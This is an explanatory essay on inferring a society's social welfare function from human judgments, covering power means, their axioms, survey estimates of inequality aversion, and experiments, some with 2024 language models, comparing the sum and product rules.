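# Inferring a society's social welfare function from human judgments

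## What is a social welfare function, and what would it mean to infer one?

A social welfare function is a rule that combines the well-being of every member of a group into one assessment of how good an outcome is for the group. The economist Abram Bergson introduced the term in a 1938 article to state precisely the value judgments on which economic advice rests. Much of the theory since then is about which function is the right one. Other research tries to infer a function from people's judgments about outcomes, or from officials' decisions, by working back to the function that would produce them.

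Suppose two people, A and B, each have a utility, a number that represents how well off they are. Under one outcome A has 9 and B has 1, and under another both have 4. We can write these outcomes as utility vectors, which list one number per person: (9, 1) and (4, 4). Adding the utilities favors (9, 1), by 10 to 8. Multiplying them favors (4, 4), by 16 to 9. Considering only the worse-off person also favors (4, 4), by 4 to 1. So someone who picks (4, 4) is not simply adding the utilities, at least if they count A and B equally, but their choice doesn't show whether they are multiplying or considering only the worse-off person.

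All of this assumes that A's 9 and B's 1 are on the same scale. Kenneth Arrow did not assume this. He used the term "social welfare function" more narrowly, for a function that takes in only each person's own ranking of the outcomes. Here A prefers (9, 1) and B prefers (4, 4), which is a deadlock. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining such rankings meets four conditions, each of which looks reasonable. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, conclude that comparing utility between people is the most promising way to avoid this result. Inferring a welfare function depends on such comparisons throughout.

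### The power-mean family

The sum, the product and the minimum look like three unrelated recipes, but they belong to one family with a single dial. To compute a power mean, raise each utility to a power p, average the results, and take the p-th root:

M(u; w, p) = (w₁u₁^p + w₂u₂^p + … + wₙuₙ^p)^(1/p)

The u's are the utilities, which must be positive. The w's are person weights, nonnegative numbers that add up to one and determine how much each individual or group counts. Unless a study uses other weights, everyone gets the same weight, 1/n. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches zero it approaches the geometric mean, which ranks outcomes exactly as the product does. The extremes p = −∞ and p = ∞ give the minimum and the maximum.

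With equal weights, the running example comes out like this:

| Power p | Inequality aversion (alpha) | Usual name | Value of (9, 1) | Value of (4, 4) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | none | 6.4 | 4 | (9, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | utilitarian | 5 | 4 | (9, 1) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 4 | 4 | tie |
| 0 | 1 | Nash | 3 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| −1 | 2 | harmonic mean | 1.8 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| −∞ | ∞ | maximin | 1 | 4 | (4, 4) |

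The vectors (9, 1) and (4, 4) tie exactly at p = 0.5, because the square roots of 9 and 1 average 2, and 2 squared is 4. They tie at no other p. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) notes that the power mean of an unequal vector rises strictly with p, while the power mean of (4, 4) is always 4. A judge who weights people equally and prefers (4, 4) therefore has a p below 0.5, and one who prefers (9, 1) has a p above it. A second comparison narrows the range. The vectors (9, 1) and (3, 3) tie at p = 0, so a judge who prefers (4, 4) to (9, 1) and (9, 1) to (3, 3) has a p between 0 and 0.5.

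Person weights complicate this. Suppose a judge takes a weighted sum, with weight w on A and 1 − w on B. Then (9, 1) is worth 9w + (1 − w), which is less than 4 when w is below 3/8. Such a judge also picks (4, 4), despite not caring about equality. So we can't tell from one choice whether a judge dislikes inequality or gives A less weight. Unequal weights aren't always a sign of favouritism, though. If A and B stand for groups, the weights may reflect how many people are in each.

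Economists mostly write the same family in isoelastic form, which adds up u^(1 − alpha)/(1 − alpha) over all persons, or the logarithm of u when alpha is 1, with alpha = 1 − p. The two versions rank every pair of outcomes identically but give different scores: at alpha = 0.5, both of our vectors score 8 in the economists' form and 4 as power means. The power mean is easier to interpret because it is the level of utility that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual outcome. Anthony Atkinson's 1970 index of inequality uses this interpretation. It is one minus the ratio of the power mean to the ordinary mean, which for (9, 1) at alpha = 0.5 is 1 − 4/5, or 0.2. A judge with that alpha would give up to a fifth of the total to have the remainder shared equally. Economists often put incomes into the formula in place of utilities, and their estimates of alpha then also reflect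 how quickly extra money loses its value to the person who has it.

### Why this family

The case for power means rests on a handful of conditions, or axioms, that a ranking of utility vectors might have to meet:

- An outcome gets better when someone's utility rises and nobody's falls.
- It makes no difference which person has which utility.
- Tiny changes in utility never cause a jump in the ranking.
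- People who are equally well off under both outcomes have no influence on the comparison between them.
- Multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number leaves the ranking as it was.

Building on older theorems by Gérard Debreu and W. M. Gorman, Cousins shows in the 2021 paper that any function that meets all five axioms ranks outcomes exactly as some power mean does. Two more axioms require that doubling all utilities doubles welfare and that a society where everyone has a utility of 1 scores 1. These fix the units of the score, so the function must itself be a power mean. They don't change how it ranks outcomes, so someone who only observes choices needs only the five listed above.

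Cousins (2023), in *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare*, derives the same family from weaker assumptions. For example, the weights require little more than the assumption that splitting a group in two should not change welfare if both parts have the same utility as the original group and the total weight stays the same.

The fifth axiom is the most demanding. Under it, multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged, but adding the same number to every utility can change it. Adding 10 to every utility in the running example changes the options to (19, 11) and (14, 14). The sum still ranks the unequal outcome higher, 30 to 28, and the minimum still ranks the equal one higher. But the product, which used to rank the equal outcome higher, now ranks the unequal one higher, 209 to 196. So a p of 0, or of 0.5, describes an attitude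 to inequality only if the utility scale has a meaningful zero.

Kevin Roberts, an economist who helped to develop this way of thinking in two papers of 1980, came back to it later. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, points out that if we can compare people's levels and their gains, but have no fixed zero, then our attitude to inequality cannot depend on how large the inequality is. According to Blackorby and Bossert, very little survives in that situation. For three or more people, the other axioms plus a weak requirement of equity leave only rules that follow the sum and leximin, a refinement of maximin that breaks ties at the bottom by looking at the next-worst-off person. If ratios of utility between people are meaningful as well, the power family returns. (They allow negative utilities, and there only powers above zero remain, with a second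 parameter for how heavily negative utilities count.)

People may not be able to make sense of such ratios. Nebel (2024) describes the scale that provides them as the strongest on which anyone could plausibly measure welfare. Roberts grants that "A is better off than B" may be easy to understand while "A is three times as well off as B" may not be. This doubt weakens the foundations of any estimate of p. Quantities like income or years of life have a natural zero, which makes them convenient for experiments, but a person's well-being isn't necessarily zero at the same point.

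The axioms so far allow any p at all, including values above 1, which reward inequality. Take p = 2 and compare (7, 1) with (4, 4). Both add up to 8. The squares of 7 and 1 average 25, so (7, 1) is worth 5, and (4, 4) is worth 4. Squaring magnifies large utilities more than small ones, so moving utility from the worse-off person to the better-off one raises the score. The transfer principle, also known as the Pigou-Dalton condition, rules this out. It requires that moving utility from a better-off to a worse-off person, without reversing their ranks, never makes things worse, and it restricts the family to p of at most 1. (At p = 1 such a transfer makes no difference, and a strict version of the principle excludes that case too.)

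I think someone inferring a function should still consider p above 1, because an estimate that cannot exceed 1 will hide a judge's or institution's preference for the well-off. The literature mostly keeps these values in. *Optimal Voting* (2026), which compares voting rules by the power mean of the voters' utilities, includes the maximum as a special case but notes that it largely represents unfairness. Cousins observes that p above 1 may turn up when one analyses an unfair system, but advises against deliberately building such a system.

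The effect of p reverses when the numbers measure harm, such as losses or error rates. A higher p then gives more weight to whoever suffers most, and the fair range is p ≥ 1. The meaning of an estimate above 1 therefore depends on whether the numbers measure benefit or harm.

That still leaves the whole range from minus infinity to 1, and further axioms conflict over how to narrow it. One that Cousins considers requires any gain in anyone's utility to count, even when somebody is at zero. This forces p above 0, because at p = 0 or below, one person at zero keeps welfare at zero however much the others gain. Another requires welfare to fall to zero as any one person's utility does, which guards against sacrificing someone completely for the benefit of others. This forces p to be 0 or below. Each axiom sounds reasonable, but no power mean satisfies both. Cousins accepts that mathematics alone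 cannot single out one notion of fairness, since people's values differ. If the axioms can't settle p, asking people is an obvious next step.

All of this assumes what economists call welfarism, the view that only people's utilities matter in judging an outcome, not how it came about. Blackorby and Bossert defend it by arguing that a social change that makes nobody better off is an empty gesture. Whether ordinary judges reason that way is an empirical question, and if they don't, no power mean will fit their judgments well.

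### What there is to infer

Researchers work with three kinds of data. With numerical ratings, a judge puts a value on each outcome, and a single answer can determine p. A judge who says that (9, 1) is as good as 4 for everybody has a p of 0.5. With pairwise comparisons, a judge only says which of two outcomes is better. This is easier, but each answer gives a bound on p instead of a value, so the number of judgments matters. With past decisions, the researcher assumes that the official thought the chosen option was better than the rejected ones, and has to estimate the utilities each option would have brought.

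"Society's welfare function" can mean several things. One possible meaning is the rule of a single judge. This is the most clearly defined, because one person can, at least in principle, be consistent.

The inferred function may also summarize many judges' rules. Each rule already combines people's welfare, so combining the rules is a second aggregation problem, and the result depends on the method. Imagine three judges who weight people equally, two with p = 1 and one with p = −1. The two with p = 1 prefer (9, 1) to (4, 4). The options tie at p = 0.5, but the average of the judges' powers is 1/3, so a society with that p would choose (4, 4). The median power is 1, which gives the majority's choice. A report that "the public's p is 1/3" could therefore be accurate as an average and still mislead readers about what most of the public would choose.

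Finally, it may be the rule implicit in policy. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) uses the decisions of American health officials during the Covid-19 pandemic as its motivating case. Closing schools, compared with leaving them open, raised the utility of medically vulnerable people and arguably lowered that of students and parents by a lot. If the officials were acting in the public interest and roughly maximising some welfare function, which one was it? The answer depends heavily on that assumption, because decisions also reflect law, lobbying, budgets and mistakes. A fitting procedure will return some p even for a government that never had a welfare function in mind. That p can usefully describe what the policies did, but it is weaker evidence of what anyone believed.

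None of these objects is the same as the correct function, if there is one. "These voters choose as if p were −1" is a claim about the voters that data can refute, whereas "governments should use p = −1" is a claim about what is right. The transfer principle is also a claim about what is right, so a respondent whose answers imply p = 1.3 violates it without refuting it. Getting from what people endorse to what a government should do requires a further premise, such as that considered judgments are evidence about fairness, or that public decisions need a basis the public accepts. Both premises are debatable, and the data can't establish either.

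Pardeshi and colleagues have two uses in mind for a learned function. One is to understand a decision maker's priorities and ideas of fairness, which requires only an accurate description. The other is to imitate a successful decision maker in new situations, which also requires someone to judge that the decisions were good. If the officials closed schools too readily, a program that correctly maximises the function learned from them will also recommend closing schools too readily.

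## How do researchers measure the public's aversion to inequality, and what do they find?

Researchers usually measure aversion to inequality by asking people what trade-off they would accept between a larger total and a more equal distribution, then working out which alpha fits the answer. The questions take four main forms: a transfer that loses money on the way, a choice between two societies, the value of an improvement at each level of well-being, and a gamble over life outcomes. Most of the studies concern income, some concern health, and two recent British ones concern life satisfaction. Their estimates of alpha run from about 0.1 to 29, and much of that range comes from differences in method.

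### Transfers with a leak

In 1975 the economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket. The more leakage people tolerate, the more averse they are to inequality. *Leaky Bucket in the Real World* (Pirttilä and Uusitalo, 2007) used this idea in a postal survey of 3,000 randomly chosen Finnish adults, 45% of whom replied. One version of the question proposed raising taxes on people with a disposable income above 3,300 euros a month to help people with less than 800 euros. High earners might work less and administration costs money, so only 25 of every 100 euros would reach the poor. Respondents could answer yes, no or don't know.

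The answer puts a bound on alpha. In the isoelastic function, one more euro for a person with income x adds x^(−alpha) to welfare. Giving a euro to the poor person therefore adds (3,300/800)^alpha, or 4.125^alpha, times as much welfare as taking a euro from the rich person removes. The transfer leaves welfare unchanged when 25 × 4.125^alpha = 100, so alpha = log 4 / log 4.125, or about 0.98. Someone who says yes has an alpha above about 1, and someone who says no has one below it.

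Each respondent saw one of four leaks, which correspond to alphas of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. The table gives their answers, along with their answers to a question about wages. The remaining respondents could not say.

| Intended alpha | Euros that reach the poor, out of 100 | Accept the transfer | Reject it | Prefer the more equal wages | Prefer the less equal wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 29.6% | 36.3% | 71.7% | 8.2% |
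| 1 | 25 | 28.6% | 36.5% | 66.0% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 6 | 23.1% | 45.5% | 60.7% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 23.5% | 44.1% | 58.2% | 18.7% |

More people rejected the transfer than accepted it even when half the money arrived, so Pirttilä and Uusitalo put the median alpha below 0.5. They note that Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999) had asked students in two countries a similar question and found medians between 0.1 and 0.2.

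The answers barely respond to the size of the leak, though. When the amount that arrives falls from 50 euros to 1.50, support drops by only six points, and almost a quarter of respondents still accept. Taken literally, their answers imply an alpha above 3. Perhaps some of them wanted to tax high earners wherever the money went, while some opponents would have rejected the transfer even with no leak. A single yes-or-no answer can't distinguish these views from a particular degree of inequality aversion.

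### Choosing between two societies

The same survey described two possible outcomes of wage negotiations. In one, a low earner gets 1,570 euros a month, an average earner 2,340 and a high earner 3,480, which is close to the actual Finnish distribution. In the version for an alpha of 1, the other outcome pays them 1,280, 2,580 and 5,190.

The alternatives come from a formula for log-normal distributions, which describe wages fairly well. If everyone had the same income, it would have to equal the mean times exp(−alpha × σ²/2) to be as good as the actual distribution, where σ² is the variance of the logarithm of income. A 10% higher mean therefore makes up for a rise in σ² of 2 × log(1.1)/alpha, so people with a lower alpha should accept a larger increase in inequality in exchange for the 10%.

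Most people chose the more equal wages in every version, so Pirttilä and Uusitalo conclude that the median alpha is above 3. Their wage figures suggest it is higher still. The formula assumes that the mean wage rises by 10%, but the questionnaire raised the average earner's wage, which is the median, by 10%. The mean therefore rose by more, which made the unequal option more attractive than they intended. A person with an alpha of 1 ranks outcomes by the product of the three wages, which is about 17.1 billion in the unequal option and 12.8 billion in the equal one. That person should strongly prefer the unequal option, although the question was meant to leave them indifferent. The person who would actually be indifferent has an alpha of about 2 in this version, and roughly 1.5, 3 and 4 in the other three. The same people's answers to the two questions therefore disagree even more than the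 published figures imply.

Of the 505 respondents who rejected the transfer, 320 preferred the more equal wages. The rank correlation between the two answers was only 0.08. According to Pirttilä and Uusitalo, a choice between income distributions had also produced a high figure in Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005), which found a median alpha between 1 and 2 among Swedish students.

### Rating each improvement directly

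In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) ask people to rate the value of improving someone's life instead of choosing between outcomes. They measure utility by life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, a choice that is open to dispute. In August 2025 the polling company YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 British adults for them. Respondents first rated their own lives and read how the population's answers are distributed. They then rated how valuable it is to move someone up by one point from different starting points. The step from 2 to 3 had a fixed value of 100, and respondents used a dial to give each of the seven higher steps a value between 0 and 100. Layard and Oparina started at 2 because only about 1% of people in Britain report anything lower.

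Alpha can be estimated from these ratings. If an extra point for someone at level u is worth u^(−alpha), then plotting the logarithm of that worth against the logarithm of u gives a straight line with slope −alpha. Layard and Oparina pooled all seven answers from each respondent and fitted the line by median regression, which minimises the sum of absolute errors and is therefore less sensitive to extreme answers than ordinary regression. They estimate an alpha of 0.48, with a standard error of 0.013. This is close to 0.5, the value at which social welfare is proportional to the sum of the square roots of everyone's life satisfaction.

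The next table compares the median ratings with the curve u^(−0.48), scaled to 100 at the first step.

| Step | 2→3 | 3→4 | 4→5 | 5→6 | 6→7 | 7→8 | 8→9 | 9→10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median rating | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Curve with alpha 0.48 | 100 | 82 | 72 | 64 | 59 | 55 | 51 | 49 |

The last step starts at 9, which is 4.5 times 2. Since 4.5^(−0.48) is about 0.49, the curve matches the median of 49. It fits well at both ends but is up to ten points too low in the middle. The median ratings fall more evenly than any power function would, so 0.48 is only an approximate summary.

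The estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. It falls to 0.39 if the regression includes the fixed step from 2 to 3, and to 0.42 if it keeps the 353 answers of zero that the main analysis drops. An ordinary regression, which estimates the mean, gives 0.62 because some respondents are far more averse to inequality than the rest. All of these values are well above 0 and below 1.

Layard and Oparina's main worry is that many people did not understand the task. When asked afterwards, 21% said that the questions made no sense to them, and this group's alpha was −0.10, compared with 0.61 among the 27% who said that the questions made complete sense. Similarly, alpha was −0.09 among respondents who rated the task as very hard and 0.51 among those at the easy end of the scale. People who struggled tended to give every step the same value, which is also what a committed utilitarian would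 do. Layard and Oparina conclude that their estimate of 0.48 may understate the public's aversion to inequality. That seems right, but excluding the confused respondents would not give a neutral estimate either. People with more education found the questions clearer, so the remaining sample would be better educated than the public.

Aversion to inequality also varies with respondents' characteristics. Alpha is around 0.5 for people who rate their own life satisfaction at 7 or below, then falls to 0.32 at 8, 0.24 at 9 and 0.14 at 10. It is 0.49 for people who give to charity and 0.36 for those who don't, 0.49 for men and 0.38 for women, and 0.48 for married people and 0.17 for widowed people. Young people appear more averse to inequality than older people, with an alpha of 0.55 for ages 18 to 34 and 0.36 from 55 up, but this difference largely disappears in the ordinary regression. Alpha does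 not differ significantly by health, volunteering or UK nation.

Alpha is higher for richer households, which is surprising because the income studies that Layard and Oparina cite find that richer people mind income inequality less. It is 0.54 for households with at least £60,000 a year and 0.44 for those below £20,000. Comprehension might explain part of this difference. If richer respondents have more education, fewer of them will have given the flat answers that pull alpha down. The published estimates compare one trait at a time, so they can't test this explanation.

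Layard and Oparina illustrate the weights by comparing two policies with the same cost. Policy A moves 1,000 people from 2 to 3, and policy B moves 1,500 people from 8 to 9. If every point counts equally, B is better. With the median weights, A scores 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 and B scores 1,500 × 50 = 75,000, so A is better. B would have to reach more than 2,000 people to score higher than A.

### Gambles over life outcomes

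Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, also studied life satisfaction in Britain, but inferred people's attitudes from the risks they would take. They recruited 300 adults who matched the population by age, sex and party. Participants read descriptions of five people's work, relationships and fitness, and the median ratings of those lives were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Death was the sixth outcome.

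Participants then chose, as patients, between a certain outcome and a treatment that could leave them better or worse off. As policymakers, they chose between a policy that gave everybody the same life and one that made some people better off and others worse off. They knew that the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose.

Each gamble started with a 1 in 2 chance of the worse outcome. Each time the participant refused, the chance fell, first to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, then 1 in 100, and eventually to one in a million. At the chance p where someone is indifferent, p times the loss equals (1 − p) times the gain, so the ratio of loss to gain, which Cooper and colleagues call lambda, is (1 − p)/p. If someone refuses the gamble at 1 in 5 and accepts it at 1 in 10, Cooper and colleagues place the point of indifference halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale,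 at about 0.14. This gives a lambda of 6.1, meaning that, to that person, losing one step is about six times as bad as gaining one is good.

That was the median in every policy gamble that did not involve death. The median was 2.2 for patients' decisions and 30.6 for the policy gamble with a risk of death. Across the gambles without death, 87% of participants were averse to inequality, and 73% were at least as averse to inequality as to risk in their own lives. Neither attitude was significantly linked to political views on a left-right scale.

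A gap in the sequence of odds affects how to interpret the 87%. Someone who accepts the first gamble gets a lambda of 0.4, and someone who refuses it but accepts at 1 in 5 gets 2.2. A participant who adds up life satisfaction has a lambda of 1 and is indifferent at 1 in 2, so a yes or no answer to a single gamble records them as either fond of inequality or clearly averse to it. Averaging over several gambles reduces this error, but some of the mild aversion may come from the design.

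Cooper and colleagues did not estimate alpha. If the median ratings were utilities, a lambda of 6.1 would correspond to an alpha of about 3 when the certain outcome is 4, about 5 when it is 6 and about 7 when it is 8. Given their sequence of odds, 6.1 could reflect any lambda between 4 and 9, but even then no single alpha fits all three gambles. Losing a step seems to matter equally wherever people are on the scale, whereas in a power function its weight depends on the ratio between the levels. These answers therefore also cast doubt on the power family.

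Layard and Oparina compared the two studies by setting the value of moving a person from 2 to 4 at 100 in both. Moving a person from 8 to 10 is then worth more than 50 on their own direct ratings, but between about 2 and 13 on the gambles, depending on how one combines the participants' answers. The low end comes from a typical lambda of 4, which makes each two-point step worth a quarter of the one below it, so the four steps from 2 to 10 are worth 100, 25, 6 and 1.6. A government using the direct ratings would consider moving 1,000 people from 2 to 4 as good as moving fewer than 2,000 people from 8 to 10. If it used the gambles, the equivalent number would be roughly 8,000 to 50,000.

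### Health

Health economists often count quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by its quality, and add them up regardless of who gets them. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, report a near-consensus among survey respondents against this unweighted sum. The few studies that ask only about differences in health, mostly by having people compare two distributions, find alphas between 1 and 10. Studies of income that use the same method find about the same range.

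Aversion is much greater when the people in worse health are also poorer. Dolan and Tsuchiya (2011) report an alpha of 29 for such cases, which Schokkaert and Tarroux find unsurprising because respondents are judging two disadvantages at once. An alpha that high is almost maximin. If one person has 50 healthy years and another has 60, an additional year for the first is worth (60/50)^29, or about 200, additional years for the second. It seems unlikely that many respondents would knowingly accept that rate. In some later studies, respondents were told what their answers implied or shown a video with arguments on both sides, and alpha was around 10.

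A few studies use the same kind of question to measure aversion to inequality in several domains. Hurley, Mentzakis and Walli-Attaei (2020) examined income, health and health that depends on income, and Costa-Font and Cowell's *Specific egalitarianism?* (2025) also compared domains. Layard and Oparina list both among the studies whose estimates of aversion to income inequality range from 1 to more than 3.

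### Why the methods disagree

Layard and Oparina summarise the income studies as giving alphas of about 0.1 to 0.5 from transfers and 1 to over 3 from comparisons of societies. They see the same pattern in their own results, with low values from direct questions and high values from lotteries or hypothetical distributions. Differences between the people surveyed can't be the main reason for the gap, because Pirttilä and Uusitalo found it within a single sample. Some respondents were confused, but this explains too little of the gap, since even those who understood Layard and Oparina's questions had alphas of only about 0.6.

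Misjudged probabilities may also help explain the gamble results. People tend to treat very small chances as larger than they are, which makes a one-in-a-thousand risk look worse and inflates lambda. Cooper and colleagues corrected for this with published estimates of how strongly people overweight small chances. Before the correction, they calculated that the actual distribution of life satisfaction in Britain, with a mean of 7.45, was only as good as everyone scoring 0.5 to 1.8 points below that mean. After it, the gap was 0.3 to 0.7 points. The correction is an extrapolation, because nobody had measured how people treat chances below 1 in 100. Even with it, the value of moving from 8 to 10 was about 13 in the gambles, far below the 50 or more in the direct ratings.

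The starting point may also matter. Schokkaert and Tarroux point out that in the Finnish survey the transfer starts from an unequal society, while the wage question seems to start from the more equal one. A preference for leaving things as they are would therefore produce both results. But they add that studies with different formulations show a similar gap, so this can't be the full explanation.

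Pirttilä and Uusitalo suggest that people may support fair wages and still oppose unconditional payments to people who don't work. The transfer question also mentions taxes, lost effort and administrative costs, and any of these could put people off. Their survey can't test these explanations because it didn't vary the reason money is lost in the transfer. An experiment by Hong and colleagues (2015), described by Schokkaert and Tarroux, comes closer to a test because it involved no tax or government. Students divided money between two other people, and raising the poorer person's payoff by one unit cost the richer person more than one. The median answer corresponds to an alpha of about 0.83, well above the usual estimates from transfer questions. The absence of a tax or government isn't the only possible reason for the difference, because the students also handled real money that belonged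 to nobody beforehand.

An alpha for income should be higher than an alpha for well-being, because it also includes the declining value of extra money. Suppose well-being is the square root of income and society adds up the square roots of well-being. Society is then adding up fourth roots of income, which is an alpha of 0.75. If well-being is logarithmic in income, even a pure utilitarian would have an alpha of 1 for income. The transfer estimates for income are therefore low even for people who don't care about equality as such. Layard and Oparina remark that their 0.48 for well-being is not very different from those estimates, but the similarity does little to confirm it.

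The answer format may also have affected the results of the two British studies. Respondents who set dials between 0 and 100 may be reluctant to give a low rating to helping anyone, which would keep the ratings close together. In the gambles, a ratio of 4 at each step compounds to 64 over three steps, and few participants would notice that their answers imply this. Neither study tested these possibilities. Researchers could do so by showing people what both sets of answers imply and asking which set they would stand by.

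## Do people prefer to maximise the sum, the product or the minimum?

In experiments that compare specific rules, most people reject both the plain sum and the strict minimum, but it is much less clear whether they favour the product. Schokkaert and Tarroux point out that most respondents don't know what utilitarianism and maximin are, and that explaining them first may influence the answers. So instead of asking people directly which they support, experimenters look for outcomes that the rules rank differently, or have groups discuss simple principles.

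### The sum against the product

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to advise a local health department. In each scenario, participants picked the "best compromise" from three proposals affecting three groups of 33 people. The benefit to each group was fewer days waiting for an appointment, fewer minutes of travel, more years of life or cheaper visits. One scenario offered the groups cost reductions of (51, 1, 1), (1, 101, 101) or (51, 51, 51) dollars. The second proposal has the largest sum, 203, and the third has the largest product, about 133,000.

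Earlier comparisons of rules mostly relied on a few hand-picked cases. Moore and colleagues instead generated scenarios by computer and sampled from those where maximising the sum and maximising the product lead to different choices. In their Focused set, where every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, the two rules differed in 162 of 19,657 scenarios, or 0.8%. In their Random set, where benefits could be any whole number from 1 to 101, they differed in about 17%. In existing data, the rate was 15% for Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of dilemmas with lists of the values for and against an action, and 0.7% for comparisons built from Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should save.

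The experiment used charts to make the numbers easier to grasp. Participants saw a bar chart in which a proposal's total area represents the sum, a three-dimensional chart in which its volume represents the product, both charts, or neither. Each of these four conditions had 102 participants, who each judged four scenarios. The table gives their answers for the Focused set, with 216 answers per condition where the rules disagree and 132 where they agree.

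| Charts | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose the third option | Chose the best option when both rules agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area (sum) | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume (product) | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |

Random guessing would give 33% in every column. In all four conditions, participants chose the product's option well above that rate and the sum's option well below it. Support for the product's option was highest with the area chart, which if anything favours the sum, so the charts didn't simply steer people to the rule they depict. Without charts, though, 29% chose a proposal that is best under neither rule, and only 42% found the best option when the rules agree, so many participants in that condition were probably guessing.

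The participants were not typical members of the public either. They were American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and only 646 of the 3,239 who tried the 13 qualifying questions about reading charts got them all right.

### What a choice of the product's option shows

Moore and colleagues claim that the product matches people's intuitions about compromise, but they don't suppose that people multiply in their heads. They link this to contractualism, the view that fair arrangements are those the parties would agree to. The link comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, in which the solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement.

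However, the Focused scenarios can't single out the product. If we ignore which group gets what, benefits of 1, 51 and 101 allow only ten different proposals. In only one pair, (101, 101, 1) and (51, 51, 51), does one proposal have the larger sum and the other the larger product. These two tie when p is about 0.53, so choosing (51, 51, 51) implies a p below 0.53, or an alpha above 0.47. That fits the product, the minimum and everything between them. Even the alpha of 0.48 that Layard and Oparina estimated for life satisfaction would be just high enough to favour (51, 51, 51).

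Some of the scenarios probably showed less than this. Proposals such as (101, 1, 1) and (51, 51, 1) have the same sum, so someone who cares only about the sum has no reason to reject the one with the larger product. Moore and colleagues report removing ties, but a reanalysis of their data suggests that some remained. In it they replaced the sum with a score that subtracts a penalty for inequality:

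(1 − k) × average benefit − k × average gap between groups

The weight k runs from 0, which gives the plain sum, to 1, which counts only the gaps. Setting k to 0.1 reduces the number of sampled scenarios that conflict with the product from 18 to 8. But a penalty that small can't reverse a real conflict, because (101, 101, 1) still scores about 54 and (51, 51, 51) about 46. So the ten scenarios that dropped out were probably ties in the sum. The Random set should contain far fewer ties, and Moore and colleagues report the same preference for the product there, so the finding doesn't depend on ties.

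When the inequality penalty has a weight k of 0.2 or 0.3, this penalised sum never conflicts with the product in the sampled scenarios, so the data can't distinguish the two. At the other weights, participants preferred the product's option whenever the two conflicted. Moore and colleagues count this as support for the product, but the results also fit people who add up the benefits and deduct something for inequality.

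They also report a strong preference for the product over the minimum. In the Focused set, the product ranks the ten possible proposals in exactly the same order as leximin, which is maximin with a tie-break. The product and the minimum can therefore disagree there only if ties in the minimum are treated as real indifference, so only the Random set can test the two rules against each other. Even in the Random set, the minimum is often easy to reject. For example, the minimum favours (25, 30, 30) over (20, 90, 90), but (20, 90, 90) has a larger product and a sum of 200 against 85.

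### Equal splits, extremes and the word "compromise"

A preference for equal splits would explain many of the answers, since (51, 51, 51) is perfectly equal, but participants must also have cared about the total to some extent. When k is 1, the penalised sum selects the most equal proposal however little it gives people, and participants still preferred the proposal with the highest product where the two differed.

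Participants may also have avoided extremes. In the one real conflict in the Focused set, the sum's option contains the highest and the lowest possible benefit, while the product's option stays in the middle, so avoiding extremes and maximising the product lead to the same choice. *Biases in choices about fairness* (Michaelson, 2015) gives some reason to suspect such a bias. Michaelson varied the share of people who gain or lose under a distribution and the size of the gains, and found several of the biases that people show in risky choices. A judge might react to one group in three getting almost nothing in much the same way as a gambler reacts to a one-in-three chance of getting almost nothing.

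The most obvious possible cause is the word "compromise". In ordinary speech, a compromise requires each side to give something up, which describes (51, 51, 51) well but not (101, 101, 1). Moore and colleagues also told language models that several parties may have to accept a slightly worse outcome "to best balance the desires of the group". They did not run a version that asked which proposal was best for the community, so the effect of the word on human participants is unknown.

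Another experiment could separate some of these explanations by adding 50 to every benefit, so that the choice is between (151, 151, 51) and (101, 101, 101). The first option would then have the larger product, about 1.16 million against 1.03 million, so people who maximise the product should switch to it. People who want equal shares, maximise the minimum or deduct a fixed penalty for gaps should choose as before. This assumes that people measure benefits from zero, as the product requires.

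### The language models of 2024

Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to five language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the area and volume calculations. The most capable models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 chose the option that maximises the product in 83% to 93% of the Focused scenarios where the rules disagree, depending on the description, and never chose the option that maximises the sum. Claude 3 Opus was similar. An older OpenAI model, davinci-002, performed at chance.

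GPT-4 did worse when the rules agree. It chose the best proposal 65% of the time with the volume description, but only 40% to 45% of the time with the other descriptions, which is not reliably better than guessing. In the Random set it beat chance under every description. GPT-4 also did much better than chance when asked directly for the largest area or volume, so the arithmetic wasn't the obstacle. A model that picked the most even proposal would produce this pattern, because that proposal is the one the product rule favours in the conflict cases but can be a poor choice elsewhere. In one answer that fits this explanation, Claude 2.1 calculated that two proposals had equal totals and picked the one that "balances the outcomes most evenly", saying the goal was a compromise.

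These 2024 findings are about models that their developers have since replaced, so they are weak evidence about current systems. They do show that comparing models with people only on the conflict cases can miss a difference in how they choose.

### A high average with a floor

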